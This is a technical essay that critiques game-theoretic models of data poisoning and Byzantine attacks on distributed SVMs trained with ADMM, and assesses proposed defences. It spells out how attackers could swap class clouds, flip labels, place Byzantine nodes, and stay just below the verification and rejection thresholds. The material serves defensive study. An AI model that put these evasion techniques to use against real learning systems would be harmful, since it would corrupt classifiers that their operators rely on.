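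To make the problem easier to solve, Zhang and Zhu let the indicators take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker's step then becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and for which fast methods exist. If every flip uses one unit of budget and Q is a whole number, the linear program always has a solution in which each label is either flipped or not. Otherwise, the solution may flip part of a label. For example, if flipping (2, 0) uses two units, the other flips use one, and Q = 1, the solution flips half of (2, 0), for a net gain of 1.1. An attacker limited to whole flips doesn't have enough budget to flip (2, 0) and can gain at most 1, by flipping (1, 1) or (2, 3).

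A half-flipped label represents an attacker who flips the label with probability ½. The objective is linear in the indicators, so for any given classifier, the half-flipped label gives the same value as the average over the attacker's random choice. Allowing fractions therefore lets the attacker use a kind of mixed strategy, though with unequal flip costs the attacker may stay within the budget only on average. The relaxed objective is also convex in the classifier, so the minimax theorem applies directly, without a result like Proposition 1. If the attacker must choose whole flips and can't randomise, a saddle point may not exist.

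The learner's reply again needs only a small change to the ADMM round. The attack on features added a term to f_v, whereas flipped labels change the upper limits in the quadratic program. The limit on each unknown λ_vn becomes V·C_l θ_vn instead of V·C_l. When the attacker flips the label of (2, 0), the limit for the row with the true label drops from 3 to 0, so that row can't influence the classifier, and the limit for the row with the false label rises from 0 to 3. If the label is half flipped, both limits are 1.5 and the two rows pull the classifier in opposite directions. The list of examples is twice as long as before, but with whole flips half of the unknowns have a limit of zero and drop out, so the quadratic program is no harder to solve.

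## What the equilibrium of this game guarantees

Zhang and Zhu use the equilibrium both to predict what an attack will do and to tell the learner how to respond. The case for designing training this way has four premises:

1. The attacker wants to raise the same quantity that the learner wants to lower.
2. The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the network.
3. The algorithm reaches the saddle point.
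4. A learner who plays its side of the saddle point is protected.

If these assumptions all hold, the left half of the saddle-point condition, K(w₀, δ) ≤ K(w₀, δ₀), guarantees that no permitted attack can push K above its equilibrium value as long as the learner plays w₀. How useful this guarantee is depends on what sort of classifier w₀ is. Zhang and Zhu do not derive that, but it follows from their formulas and published settings.

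### The classifier at the saddle point

Without an attack cost, the attacker's best reply adds V_a C_l √C_δ ‖w‖ to the objective at each compromised node. Once all the nodes agree on one w and b, the learner therefore minimises

(V/2)‖w‖² + V·C_l × (sum of all hinge losses on the clean data) + V_a² C_l √C_δ ‖w‖.

This is a support vector machine (SVM) with a second penalty on the length of w. The standard SVM penalty, on the squared length, is flat at w = 0, so any pull from the data moves w away from zero. The second penalty grows at a constant rate with the length, so w stays at exactly zero unless the data pull harder than the penalty.

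We can easily bound the strength of that pull. A hinge loss is never less than 1 − y(w·x + b). If the two classes have equally many examples, b cancels when we sum over the examples, so the total loss is at least N − w·s, where N is the number of examples and s is the sum of the products yx over all examples. The data can therefore lower the objective by at most V·C_l ‖s‖ per unit of ‖w‖. If the penalty coefficient V_a² C_l √C_δ is larger than that, the learner's best choice is w = 0.

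In one of the 2018 experiments, six fully connected nodes hold 40 examples each, drawn from two Gaussian clouds centred on (1, 1) and (3, 3). The attacker controls one node, with C_l = 1, C_δ = 10⁸ and C_a = 0.01. With 120 examples in each class, s is about (240, 240) and its length is 339, so the data pull with a strength of about 6 × 339 ≈ 2,040. The penalty coefficient is larger, at 10,000, so if attacks were free, the equilibrium classifier would be w = 0, which gives every input the same label. A budget of about 4 million would be enough for this, and the experiment's budget, C_δ, is 24 times as large.

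The small attack cost changes the answer slightly, because the attacker now ignores any feature whose weight is at most C_a/(V_a C_l) = 0.01. The learner can therefore use weights up to 0.01 without a penalty, and it chooses w = (0.01, 0.01). Without an attack, both weights would be about 1.2.

This tiny w still points in the right direction, from one cloud to the other, so the classifier's accuracy depends on the offset b. With b = −0.04, the boundary runs midway between the clouds and the classifier gets about 8 percent of new points wrong, the best any classifier can do on this data. But the learner's objective is the same for every b from about −0.95 to 0.9, and nearly all of these values put both clouds on the same side of the boundary. If one class has one more example than the other, b moves to the end of that range and the classifier assigns every point to the larger class. The risk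 at equilibrium can therefore be 8 percent or 50 percent, depending on b.

The budget of C_δ = 10⁸ is hard to defend. The budget is meant to exclude changes that the learner would notice, but this one lets the attacker move each of the node's 40 points by 1,581, when the centres of the clouds are 2.8 apart. A crude check for outliers would catch this.

Zhang and Zhu's first experiment uses a smaller budget. Three nodes hold 80 examples each from the same clouds, the attacker controls all three, and the budgets add up to 7,500. The penalty coefficient is then at most 450, well below the pull of about 1,020, so w doesn't collapse. For large samples from these clouds, the equilibrium weights are about 0.37 each and the boundary stays midway between the clouds. The attack makes w shorter but causes almost no extra errors. Yet they report that the attack left both the distributed SVM (DSVM) and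 a central SVM unable to separate the classes. Either the algorithm did not reach the saddle point or the experiment differed from its published description.

### Best replies that never settle

Zhang and Zhu conclude that the algorithm converges to the saddle point for any data and any network. They reason that a saddle point exists, ADMM finds the learner's best reply to any fixed attack, and the attacker's best reply is easy to compute.

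Players who alternate best replies may never reach the equilibrium, even when those replies are easy to compute. In one simple game, the learner picks a number w to minimise w²/2 + wδ, and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1 to maximise the same quantity. The saddle point is w = 0 and δ = 0. The attacker's best reply is δ = 1 if w is positive and δ = −1 if it is negative, and the learner's is w = −δ. Starting from w = 1, the attacker plays 1, the learner moves to −1, the attacker switches to −1, and the learner returns to 1. They repeat this cycle forever and never get closer to the saddle point.

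ADMM moderates the learner's reply by pulling each node towards its own and its neighbours' previous classifiers. If two linked nodes both play this game with η = 1, the learner's step at each node is w ← (2w − δ)/3. The table compares this with exact best replies and with fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the other's past choices (here starting from w = 1 and δ = 0).

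| Round | w, exact best replies | w, with ADMM's pull | Average w, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| In the long run | 1 and −1 in turn | 0.2 and −0.2 in turn | 0 |

ADMM's pull makes the cycle smaller but does not end it. If every node has B neighbours and plays this game, w ends up alternating between plus and minus 1/(1 + 4ηB). With η = 1 and five neighbours, these values are ±1/21.

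The published settings have the same problem on a larger scale. For w = (0.01, 0.01) to be the learner's best reply in the six-node experiment, δ must have a length of about 2,040. The attacker's step returns either zero or a vector of length 10,000, unless the larger weight is exactly 0.01. A full-length attack is far too strong for equilibrium. If it starts when the weights are near 1.2, one round moves the compromised node's weights to about −600, and the attacker then reverses direction.

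The experiments might not have revealed such a cycle. Zhang and Zhu treat a run as converged when the average risk over the last 40 rounds changes by less than 0.00001. If the risk alternated between 10 and 80 percent, every 40-round average would be exactly 45 percent, so the run would count as converged.

Another warning sign is that their reported risks vary more than the saddle point alone can explain. When all nodes agree, the objective doesn't depend on the links between them or, in the simplified game, on which node the attacker controls. Every connected network that holds the same data therefore has the same saddle points. But with the same budget and cost on two six-node networks, the reported average risks range from 28 to 43 percent, depending on the links and the target. The loosely determined offset may be responsible, or the algorithm may not have converged.

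Mathematicians do have convergence results for games of this kind. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, let both players move continuously towards their current best replies instead of jumping to them. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the gap

max over δ of K(w, δ) − min over w of K(w, δ),

which adds up what the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. It is zero only at a saddle point. In the small game above, the gap is |w| + w²/2 + δ²/2, and it stays at 2 throughout the cycle of exact best replies. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that under continuous movement the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), provided that K is continuous, convex for one player and concave for the other, and that both sets of options are convex, closed and bounded. The DSVM game meets these conditions once we cap the size of the learner's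 w and b.

Continuous movement is an idealisation, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) cautions that its convergence generally doesn't carry over to step-by-step updates. Hofbauer and Sorin prove convergence for steps that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, as in fictitious play, which moves 1/n of the way in round n. With small steps of constant size, play only reaches a neighbourhood of the saddle points. These theorems also assume that the learner computes a full best reply at each step, which for a DSVM means running ADMM to convergence, so they do not cover an attacker who moves after every ADMM round.

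A simpler method is to put the attacker's best payoff at a compromised node into the learner's objective and drop the attacker from the algorithm. That payoff is a convex function of w, and it is just a multiple of ‖w‖ if attacking carries no penalty. The resulting problem is an ordinary convex one, which ADMM can solve without cycling. The failure of the published proof is therefore a flaw in the method of computing the saddle point, and the saddle point can still serve as a design target.

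### More loss without more errors, and the reverse

A real attacker wants the model to make errors on new data, perhaps only on one kind of input, and training loss is only a proxy for those errors. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu proposed future work on attackers who target one class of examples.

The saddle-point condition limits K for every permitted attack, so an attacker with some other aim can't push K higher than one who tries to maximize it. But this guarantee covers only K, which differs in two ways from what the learner cares about.

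One difference is that K subtracts the attack cost, so the learner's actual loss can exceed the equilibrium value of K by whatever the attacker is willing to spend. In the six-node example, moving from w = 0 to w = (0.01, 0.01) lowers the learner's loss on clean data by about 29, but it lets an attacker who ignores the cost raise the loss by as much as 141. A learner who wants a guarantee against every attacker should therefore set C_a to zero, or at least below any plausible cost.

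The other difference is more serious, because training loss and errors can change independently. In the opening experiment, the equilibrium attack shortens w to a third of its length but causes almost no errors. The attacker could instead shift every point of one class by (2, 2) and every point of the other by (−2, −2), so that the two clouds swap places but keep their labels. This uses 80 × 8 = 640 of each node's budget of 2,500. An ordinary DSVM then learns a reversed classifier, which gets about 92 percent of clean test points wrong. The corrupted data are just as easy to separate, so training loss is as low as without an attack, and the attacker in the game would gain nothing.

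The example also shows that the equilibrium limits the training objective but not the test error, even though the attacker in the model knows everything. Whatever the attacker does to the data, ordinary training in the original game ends with a value of K, the objective computed from the corrupted data, no higher than its minimax value. But an attack within the attacker's limits causes a test error of 92 percent, where the saddle point of the simplified game implies 8 percent.

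### A guarantee from the data the learner actually has

The assumption of a fully informed attacker is easier to accept, since its only price is excessive caution if real attackers are much weaker.

But the model also gives the learner information it wouldn't have in practice. The update at a compromised node uses both the clean examples and the term V_a C_l δ_v, while a real node has only the altered examples x − δ, without δ itself. If it had the clean examples, it could train on those instead. Zhang and Zhu write that the learner may be unable to tell which nodes are under attack.

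The best answer is that in the original game, before it is simplified, the learner minimises the hinge losses on the altered examples, which it can do without knowing δ. In the version that weights every loss equally, the learner is an ordinary DSVM running on whatever data it has. The term with δ appears only because Proposition 1 rewrites the problem in terms of the clean examples. On this reading, the algorithm simulates an ordinary learner and an attacker who keeps adapting, which makes sense as a forecast but adds nothing to the node's defences.

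A learner can get some protection from the regularised SVM. Moving an example by a distance d changes its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖. For any classifier, therefore,

(loss on the clean data) ≤ (loss on the altered data) + c‖w‖,

where c is the total distance by which the attacker moved the examples. The learner can compute the right-hand side if it has an upper limit for c, and it can train by minimising it. Since every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, this also limits the number of errors on the clean training examples. Xu and colleagues extend the link to new data by treating test examples as slightly displaced copies of the training examples. They prove that the error rate is at most the average hinge loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖ and a term that vanishes as the sample grows. Their theorem requires training and test examples from the same distribution, so in a poisoned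 system it applies to the clean examples and has to be combined with the inequality above.

The learner needs a value for c to use this inequality, but it doesn't need to know which nodes are compromised. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner who is unsure of c use its expected value. If c is random and the disturbance is the worst possible for that c, the average worst case is a penalty with this expected value as its coefficient. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no attack, and that otherwise the attacker can move the examples by a total of 450. The coefficient is then 45. This protects the learner on average, but it may be much too weak if the attack happens.

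### Errors in the size of the attack

Proposition 1, which replaces all the changes at a node with one vector, can overstate or understate the attack. It requires non-separable data. Xu and colleagues note that for separable data the penalty is only an upper limit on the harm, so the learner is too cautious but remains safe. In the four-point SVM example, moving (2, 0) by a distance of 1 added only 0.494 to its loss, but the formula would add 0.894 for a node that held only that point. Separable nodes are common in practice. For example, a node that holds images of only one digit is always separable.

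The formula can understate the attack because it ignores that a limit on squared distances lets the attacker gain by spreading its changes over several examples. With a limit of 1 on the sum of squares in the four-point example, moving the stray point alone raises the total loss by 0.894. Moving it and the two points on the edge of the band by 0.577 each raises the total loss by 1.55. At a node with N_v examples, the attacker can move them by a total of √(N_v C_δ), compared with √C_δ if it moves only one, so the formula can understate the attack by a factor of up to √N_v.

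This factor changes the result of the opening experiment. With 80 examples at each node, the penalty coefficient rises from 450 to about 4,030, well above the pull of 1,020, and the learner's best choice becomes w = 0. This choice is sensible against an attacker who can swap the clouds at every node, because if the learner can't rule out a swap, its data contain no reliable information about which cloud is which. The collapse in the six-node experiment does not depend on this error, because a larger penalty would only hold w at zero more firmly.

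The label-flipping game also has a gap, because Zhang and Zhu let the attacker flip fractions of a label, but this gap does the learner little harm. An attacker who can flip fractions can still make every whole flip, so a classifier that limits the loss against fractional flips also limits it against whole ones. In their experiments, each flip uses one unit of a whole-number budget, so fractions give the attacker no advantage and the learner's best choice stays the same.

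A defence can work better in practice than its theoretical guarantees suggest. One could test this by training an ordinary DSVM and one with the saddle-point penalty on the same corrupted dataset, then comparing their risks on clean test data. In their tests of the game, Zhang and Zhu instead compare the DSVM under attack with the same DSVM without an attack. This measures the attacker's strength but not how much the learner gains by playing the game.

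## Network shape, extra data and checks between neighbours

Zhang and Zhu simulated the attacks on networks of 3 to 12 nodes, and most nodes held 20 to 80 training examples. The examples came from Gaussian clouds like those above, from Spambase (a public collection of emails marked as spam or legitimate), and from handwritten 2s and 9s in the MNIST collection. In 2018, they compared networks by running each experiment 20 times with fresh samples and averaging the risk at which each run settled. The learner used C_l = 1 and η = 1, and the attacker changed features or flipped labels as specified in the game.

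### How much damage the attacks did

The next table shows the average risk on Spambase, in percent, that Zhang and Zhu reported in their 2020 paper. The last row has two entries per attack because they tried two choices of compromised nodes.

| Network | No attack | Labels flipped | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, 2 neighbours each | 11.6 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
| 6 nodes, 5 neighbours each | 10.6 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
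| 12 nodes, 2 neighbours each | 13.5 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| 6 nodes, 1 to 5 neighbours | 11.7 | 29.5 or 26.9 | 36.4 or 34.6 |

Label flipping nearly tripled the risk in the first network, and changing the features brought it close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The differences between networks are much smaller, and some existed before the attack. All four networks hold 240 training examples in total, so without an attack they should all reach about the same classifier. The 12-node network's risk of 13.5 percent without an attack may mean that training there had not finished. Label flipping added 21.5 points in that network and 20.7 points in the six-node network with the same number of neighbours, so most of the gap between their final risks of 35.0 and 32.3 percent existed before the attack.

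In another set of runs, the attacker flipped labels in a fully connected network of six nodes with 40 examples each. The strongest attack could flip 30 labels at each of four nodes, half of all the labels in the network. The risk was lower when the attacker controlled only one node, or could flip only 10 labels at each of the four. At C_a = 5 the attack had no effect. With four compromised nodes, a flip at this value benefits the attacker only if it raises an example's hinge loss by more than 3.3.

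### How clean nodes come to share the error

The attack affects clean nodes through the multipliers. In the chain A–B–C with A compromised, node B settles at w = 0.7, although it would settle at 1.5 if it trained alone. B's multiplier ends at 0.4, which adds a penalty of 0.8 per unit of w and makes 0.7 optimal for B. Without the attack, the multiplier ends at 0.25 and B settles at 1.

The hinge loss rises at a constant rate, which limits the pull of B's example. The multiplier can grow without limit, so B must eventually agree with its neighbours. More clean data at B would change the value the nodes agree on, but wouldn't stop them from agreeing.

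One published result doesn't fit this account. In a three-node network with one compromised node, Zhang and Zhu found a much higher risk at that node than at the two clean ones. If the consensus constraints had held, all three nodes would have had the same classifier and almost the same risk on test data from the same source. So the nodes had not reached agreement, and the run had not reached the saddle point.

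In Zhang and Zhu's simulations with one of six nodes compromised, the risk rose quickly after the attack began and returned slowly to its old level after it ended. The attack's starting time made little difference to the final risk under attack. Recovery is probably slow because training on clean data has to reverse the build-up of multipliers from the attack. But the simulated attack ends when δ returns to zero and the node trains on its original examples again, which a hospital couldn't do without a backup if an attacker had overwritten its records.

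Zhang and Zhu also simulated attackers who send false messages, on fully connected networks of 4 and 8 nodes. The attacker added random noise between 0 and R to every number in a message. R was 1 for captured nodes, 0.05 or 0.02 for intercepted links, and 0.01 for Sybil nodes, which return a node's own classifier to it with the noise added. The risk rose with the number of compromised nodes or links. When more than half were compromised, the classifier did no better than random labelling.

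The multipliers also explain why so little noise does harm. When two honest neighbours disagree, one multiplier rises by as much as the other falls, so the multipliers across the network sum to zero. A Sybil node breaks this balance because its noise is never negative. The victim's own values therefore always look too low, and each multiplier keeps falling indefinitely, by about R/4 per round on average. With R = 0.01, it falls by 1 every 400 rounds.

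### Fewer nodes

Zhang and Zhu conclude that networks with fewer nodes, more neighbours per node and an even spread of links are safer. The main evidence about the number of nodes comes from runs that placed the same 180 examples on one, three or six nodes, all controlled by the attacker. The table gives the risk under attack from their 2018 paper.

| Network | Gaussian clouds | Digits |
|---|---|---|
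| One computer | 41.74 | 44.32 |
| 3 nodes, fully connected | 42.15 ± 0.24 | 45.26 ± 0.62 |
| 6 nodes, fully connected | 43.59 ± 0.39 | 46.34 ± 0.57 |
| 6 nodes, 2 neighbours each | 44.20 ± 0.33 | 46.85 ± 0.36 |

They fixed the sum of the budgets C_δ over all nodes so that "the attacker has the same ability in different networks". In fact the attacker becomes stronger as the number of nodes grows. If V nodes share a total budget C, each has C/V, and the vector δ_v at each node can have length √(C/V). The lengths add up to

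V × √(C/V) = √(V·C).

C was 100,000 for the Gaussian clouds, so the total is 316 on one computer, 548 on three nodes and 775 on six. Relative to the hinge losses, the attack term in the objective also grows by a factor of √V, so going from three nodes to six strengthens the attack by 41 percent.

This advantage exists only in the simplified game. Suppose the attacker can move each example separately and spreads the budget evenly over 180 examples. Each example then moves by √(C/180), and the total distance is √(180·C), or about 4,240, regardless of how many nodes hold the examples. There is therefore no reason to expect that splitting the data helps the attacker in the original game.

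The saddle point of the simplified game does not predict the ranking in the table either. The data's pull on w is at most about 255 in these units, which is less than the attack term even on one computer. The equilibrium weights are therefore close to zero in every row, and the risk again depends on the loosely determined offset. The attack's extra strength may still affect the runs, because the algorithm applies it in every round.

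### Degree, balance and distance

The two six-node networks in the table have the same budget per node, so they can be compared fairly. Their results on the Gaussian clouds differ by 0.61 points. If the ± values are standard deviations over the 20 runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.11, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If they are standard errors, the difference is only 1.2 times its own standard error and could be due to chance. In both cases, it is much smaller than the 35 points that the attack adds.

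Giving each node more neighbours can't change the saddle point, but it reduces how far an attack can shift the node's weights in each round of training. The learner's step divides the attack vector by 1 + 2ηB, where B is the number of neighbours. In the six-node networks, a full-strength attack shifts a node's weights by up to 155 per round with two neighbours and up to 70 with five, if nothing else changes in response. When the algorithm doesn't converge, its weights therefore swing less in a dense network.

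Balance has a larger effect. Zhang and Zhu compared a star, in which one hub has five neighbours, with a chain. Both have six nodes and five links, and the attacker compromised one node with the same budget each time. Distance in the table is the average number of links between the compromised node and the others.

| Compromised node | Neighbours | Average distance | Gaussian clouds | Spambase | Digits |
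|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of the star | 5 | 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Outer node of the star | 1 | 1.8 | 35.5 | 39.9 | 41.9 |
| Inner node of the chain | 2 | 1.8 or 2.2 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| End of the chain | 1 | 3 | 28.1 | 36.6 | 33.5 |

Zhang and Zhu take these results to show that high-degree nodes are more dangerous targets and that balanced networks are safer, but distance from the attacked node explains the results at least as well. An outer node of the star and the end node of the chain each have one neighbour, yet the risks from attacking them differ by 8 points on the digits. The attack does the most damage when every other node is one link away and the least when the other nodes are three links away on average. Four cases can only suggest this explanation, but it is consistent with the error spreading one link per round.

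*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) studies the same question for nodes that average their neighbours' models. It treats degree and similar measures as heuristics, and proposes computing how much of the attacker's influence reaches the honest nodes within the T rounds of training. If W is the matrix of averaging weights, then (Wᵗ)_ik is the share of a disturbance at node k that reaches node i after t rounds. The paper's measure, Byzantine Placement Influence, adds these shares over all rounds and all compromised nodes k, then averages over the honest nodes i.

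In the six-node star, their rule gives each link a weight of 1/6. The measure is then T/6 for the hub. For an outer node, it starts lower and catches up with the hub's value.

| Rounds of training | Hub | Outer node | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 8.33 | 7.53 | 1.1 |

The hub's advantage fades because repeated averaging eventually spreads any disturbance evenly. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' result that the final error of the weighted mean doesn't depend on network shape. Position matters when training is short or when the effect dies out as it spreads. In a ring, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor survived only a limited number of hops from its source.

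In their experiments on six families of networks, placements chosen by this measure were consistently among the most damaging and remained effective against robust aggregation rules. Placement makes no difference in a fully connected network or when there is a server. Many earlier tests picked the attacker's nodes at random or by hand, so a defence may have looked strong because the attackers were poorly placed.

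### What robust gossip requires of a network

In gossip, nodes exchange models with their neighbours and average them. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, ask how many Byzantine neighbours any robust gossip method can tolerate. Each honest node starts with a vector, and the nodes try to find the mean of the honest vectors. Gaucher et al. require, at minimum, that a method bring the honest nodes closer to that mean, on average, than they were at the start.

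The answer depends on b, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, and μ, the *algebraic connectivity* of the network formed by the honest nodes. This connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each honest node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link between honest nodes. It is zero if the honest nodes are split into groups with no links between them, and it grows as the nodes become harder to separate.

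Gaucher and colleagues prove that if μ ≤ 2b, no method can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values. They also construct a method, CS₊, that guarantees one whenever μ > 4b. In CS₊, each node shortens the longest differences between its own vector and its neighbours' vectors before it takes its step. With a weight of 1 per link and a single Byzantine node, b is 1, so the thresholds for μ are 2 and 4. The six-node networks above compare as follows.

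| Network | Byzantine node | μ of the honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | any | 5 |
| Star | outer node | 1 |
| Star | hub | 0 |
| Ring | any | 0.38 |
| Chain | end | 0.38 |
| Chain | inner node | 0 |

Only the fully connected network has a guarantee. This supports the advice to add links, and much more strongly than a gap of 0.61 points does. (A low μ doesn't prove that every method fails on that particular network, only that a guarantee based on μ and b is impossible.)

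The advice to use fewer nodes has no such support. In a fully connected network, μ equals the number of honest nodes, so a network of three nodes can't guarantee anything against one Byzantine node, but a network of six can. The guarantee depends on the share of Byzantine nodes, which must be below a third, and below a fifth for CS₊. Size does hurt in sparse networks. The spectral gap, a related measure of how quickly information mixes, shrinks in proportion to 1/m² for a ring of m nodes and 1/m for a grid, according to *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026). It stays roughly constant for complete networks and stars. The gap alone is a poor guide to training speed, which depends on all the eigenvalues, according to *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026).

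More rounds of gossip don't always help. Each round brings the honest nodes closer together but lets the Byzantine nodes shift the honest nodes' mean a little. Gaucher and colleagues show that these shifts can add up until the honest nodes agree on a value farther from the true mean than they were at the start. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) finds that when nodes combine rankings, disagreement among honest nodes likewise falls over time while contamination grows.

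Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the network's shape. It finds the two parts of the honest network with the weakest connection between them and pushes them in opposite directions. In a test on handwritten digits, it disrupted three of the four methods more than two older attacks did, while CS₊ held up well.

### Choosing the network and adding examples

Zhang and Zhu (2017) derived four defences from the simulation results. The simplest is to choose a safer network. They compared a fully connected three-node network that had 80 examples per node with three six-node networks that had 40 examples per node. The three-node network and the fully connected six-node network had the lowest risks.

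The attacker compromised one node in the small network and two in each of the others, so that it could always alter 80 examples. But each compromised node had its own budget of 500,000, so the attacker's total budget was twice as large in the larger networks. The attack term is also twice as large there relative to the hinge losses. Comparing the six-node networks with each other avoids this problem, and those with more links again did better.

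Using fewer nodes makes each round of training slower, because each node holds more examples and its work grows with the cube of that number. A node with 80 examples needs about eight times as long per round as one with 40. New links can also be expensive or impossible to add. Zhang and Zhu suggest this defence for systems that can easily rearrange their connections, such as wireless temperature sensors in a building.

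A learner that cannot change its network can add training examples instead. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and Zhu doubled the data at the compromised node of a three-node network from 50 to 100 examples. On Spambase, the risk under attack fell from 37.8 to 33.7 percent, while the risk without an attack hardly changed. On the digits, the risk under attack fell from 36.1 to 31.5 percent, but the risk without an attack also fell, from 18.5 to 15.7 percent. More than half of the improvement on the digits was therefore the ordinary benefit of more data.

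The 2017 experiments also found that extra examples help more at compromised nodes than at clean ones. This finding is hard to apply, because the learner may not know which nodes are compromised. It also depends on the simplified attack, which has the same strength however many examples the node holds. In the original game, the attacker can move the new examples too. If a compromised node goes from 50 to 100 examples, the attacker can move them by up to 41 percent more in total with the same budget, while the network's data grow by only a third, from 150 to 200 examples. By this count, the extra data slightly favour the attacker, who would gain nothing if the 50 new examples went to a clean node instead.

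### Ignoring neighbours that differ too much

The verification test needs no new data or links. After each exchange, node v compares its classifier with each neighbour's and ignores any neighbour whose classifier differs by more than a tolerance τ. It updates its multiplier and takes its next step using only the remaining neighbours, then checks all of them again in the following round.

Zhang and Zhu tested this on four nodes, one of them compromised, with 60 examples each. (They give the network's degree as 0.4, though a connected network of four nodes can't have a degree below 0.5.) With τ = 0.1 on the Gaussian clouds, the overall risk fell, and a clean node did almost as well as it did without an attack. The compromised node did worse than with no defence, because it no longer received its neighbours' better classifiers. On Spambase, τ = 10 let some of the misleading information through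 and gave a higher risk than τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.001, the risk was higher than with no defence, and even without an attacker the network never reached its normal accuracy.

The test relies on honest nodes having nearly equal classifiers in every round, but ADMM guarantees this only at the end. In the chain A–B–C without an attack, the weights after the first round are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. With τ = 0.1, every node ignores its neighbours, trains alone, and arrives at 1, 1.5 and 0.6. These values are even farther apart, so the links never reopen and the nodes never reach their common answer of 1. The danger is greatest when honest nodes have very different data, as in the experiment by Forero and colleagues where each node had images of only one digit.

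An attacker who knows τ can also stay just below it. Suppose a Byzantine neighbour of B always reports a value almost 0.1 below B's own. With η = ½, each report raises B's multiplier by about 0.025. After 16 rounds, the neighbour alone has added 0.4, as much as the whole multiplier that held B at 0.7 in the earlier attack, and it can keep adding more. The Sybil attack already stays below τ in this way. For a spam filter with 57 weights and an offset, noise of at most 0.01 per number changes the classifier by at most 0.08, which passes the test at τ = 0.1.

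Gaucher and colleagues point out that a fixed clipping threshold can't be robust in their sense, because a bad neighbour can still differ by the full threshold once the honest nodes nearly agree. CS₊ therefore resets its threshold each round from the differences the node observes, which requires an upper limit on b but no τ. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) instead uses statistics to identify the Byzantine nodes, and gives guarantees for both the identification and the training.

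### Refusing updates that change too much

The rejection test looks at how much a node's own state changes from one round to the next. Node v computes the residual

J_v = η Σ_u ‖change in m_vu‖² + (2/η) ‖change in α_v‖²,

where m_vu is again the midpoint between the classifiers of v and its neighbour u. If J_v has grown by more than a factor ρ since the previous round, the node refuses the update. The test builds on a theorem that the sum of these residuals over all nodes never rises during ordinary ADMM training. No node can see the whole sum, so each checks its own part, and setting ρ above 1 leaves some room for local increases.

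Zhang and Zhu tried three values of ρ on Spambase, again with four nodes, one of them compromised. With ρ = 1.5, the risk under attack fell and training without an attack was unaffected. Setting ρ = 1 also lowered the risk under attack, but it slowed training without an attack. With ρ = 100, the attack did more damage than with no test. Zhang and Zhu explain that wrong updates still pass the test and accumulate. Wrong updates also accumulate without the test, so this doesn't explain why the test made the damage worse.

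They also offer a proof that honest nodes always stay within the limit when ρ is above 1. They argue that if one node exceeds it, its residual at round t + 1 is more than ρ^(t+1) times its starting value, so it grows exponentially and eventually pushes up the total, which the theorem rules out. This assumes the node exceeds the limit in every round. A single violation multiplies the residual only once, and the total can still fall if other nodes' residuals shrink.

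The three-node chain provides a counterexample, with clean data and the same settings as before.

| Round | Total residual | Residual at node C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 0.0046 | 0.000055 |
| 7 | 0.0026 | 0.000090 |

In round 2, node C's residual rises by 6 percent, so it would fail the test at ρ = 1. In round 7 it rises by 64 percent and would fail even at ρ = 1.5, although nobody is attacking and the total is falling. The false alarm in round 7 would do little harm because all three weights are already within 10 percent of their final values. But the proposition is false as stated, and ρ has to be chosen from experience with the particular system.

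The attack on this chain passes the test. It begins in round 2, when the residuals from the start of training are still large. Node A's weight drops from 1 to 0.25, yet its residual falls from 0.34 to 0.13. From round 2 to round 4, no node's residual grows by more than 6 percent, so every node accepts every update at ρ = 1.5.

The test is better suited to an attack that begins after training has settled, when any sudden change stands out. An attacker who knows ρ can build up such an attack gradually, since a residual that grows by a factor of 1.5 per round is more than 3,000 times larger after 20 rounds. Zhang and Zhu's simulated attacker doesn't try this. It keeps choosing its best reply to the current classifier and ignores τ and ρ, although under Kerckhoffs's principle it could know both.

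The test can't detect an attacker who corrupts the data before training begins. The theorem about the total residual holds for any training data, so it still holds when a node runs ADMM correctly on corrupted examples.

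## Games in which one side moves first or randomises

An attacker who knows τ and ρ can evade both tests, because a learner whose defence is public has in effect moved first. The order of moves doesn't change the value of the simplified DSVM game, but it matters in other games. In those games, the learner can look for a rule that still works after the attacker responds to it, or make part of the rule unpredictable.

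### Committing to a rule

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model a learner that moves first by choosing a predictor. A data generator, such as a spammer, follows by changing the data that the predictor will face. The learner's problem is *bilevel*, meaning that the learner optimises its predictor while treating the follower's data as the solution of a second optimisation problem that depends on that predictor.

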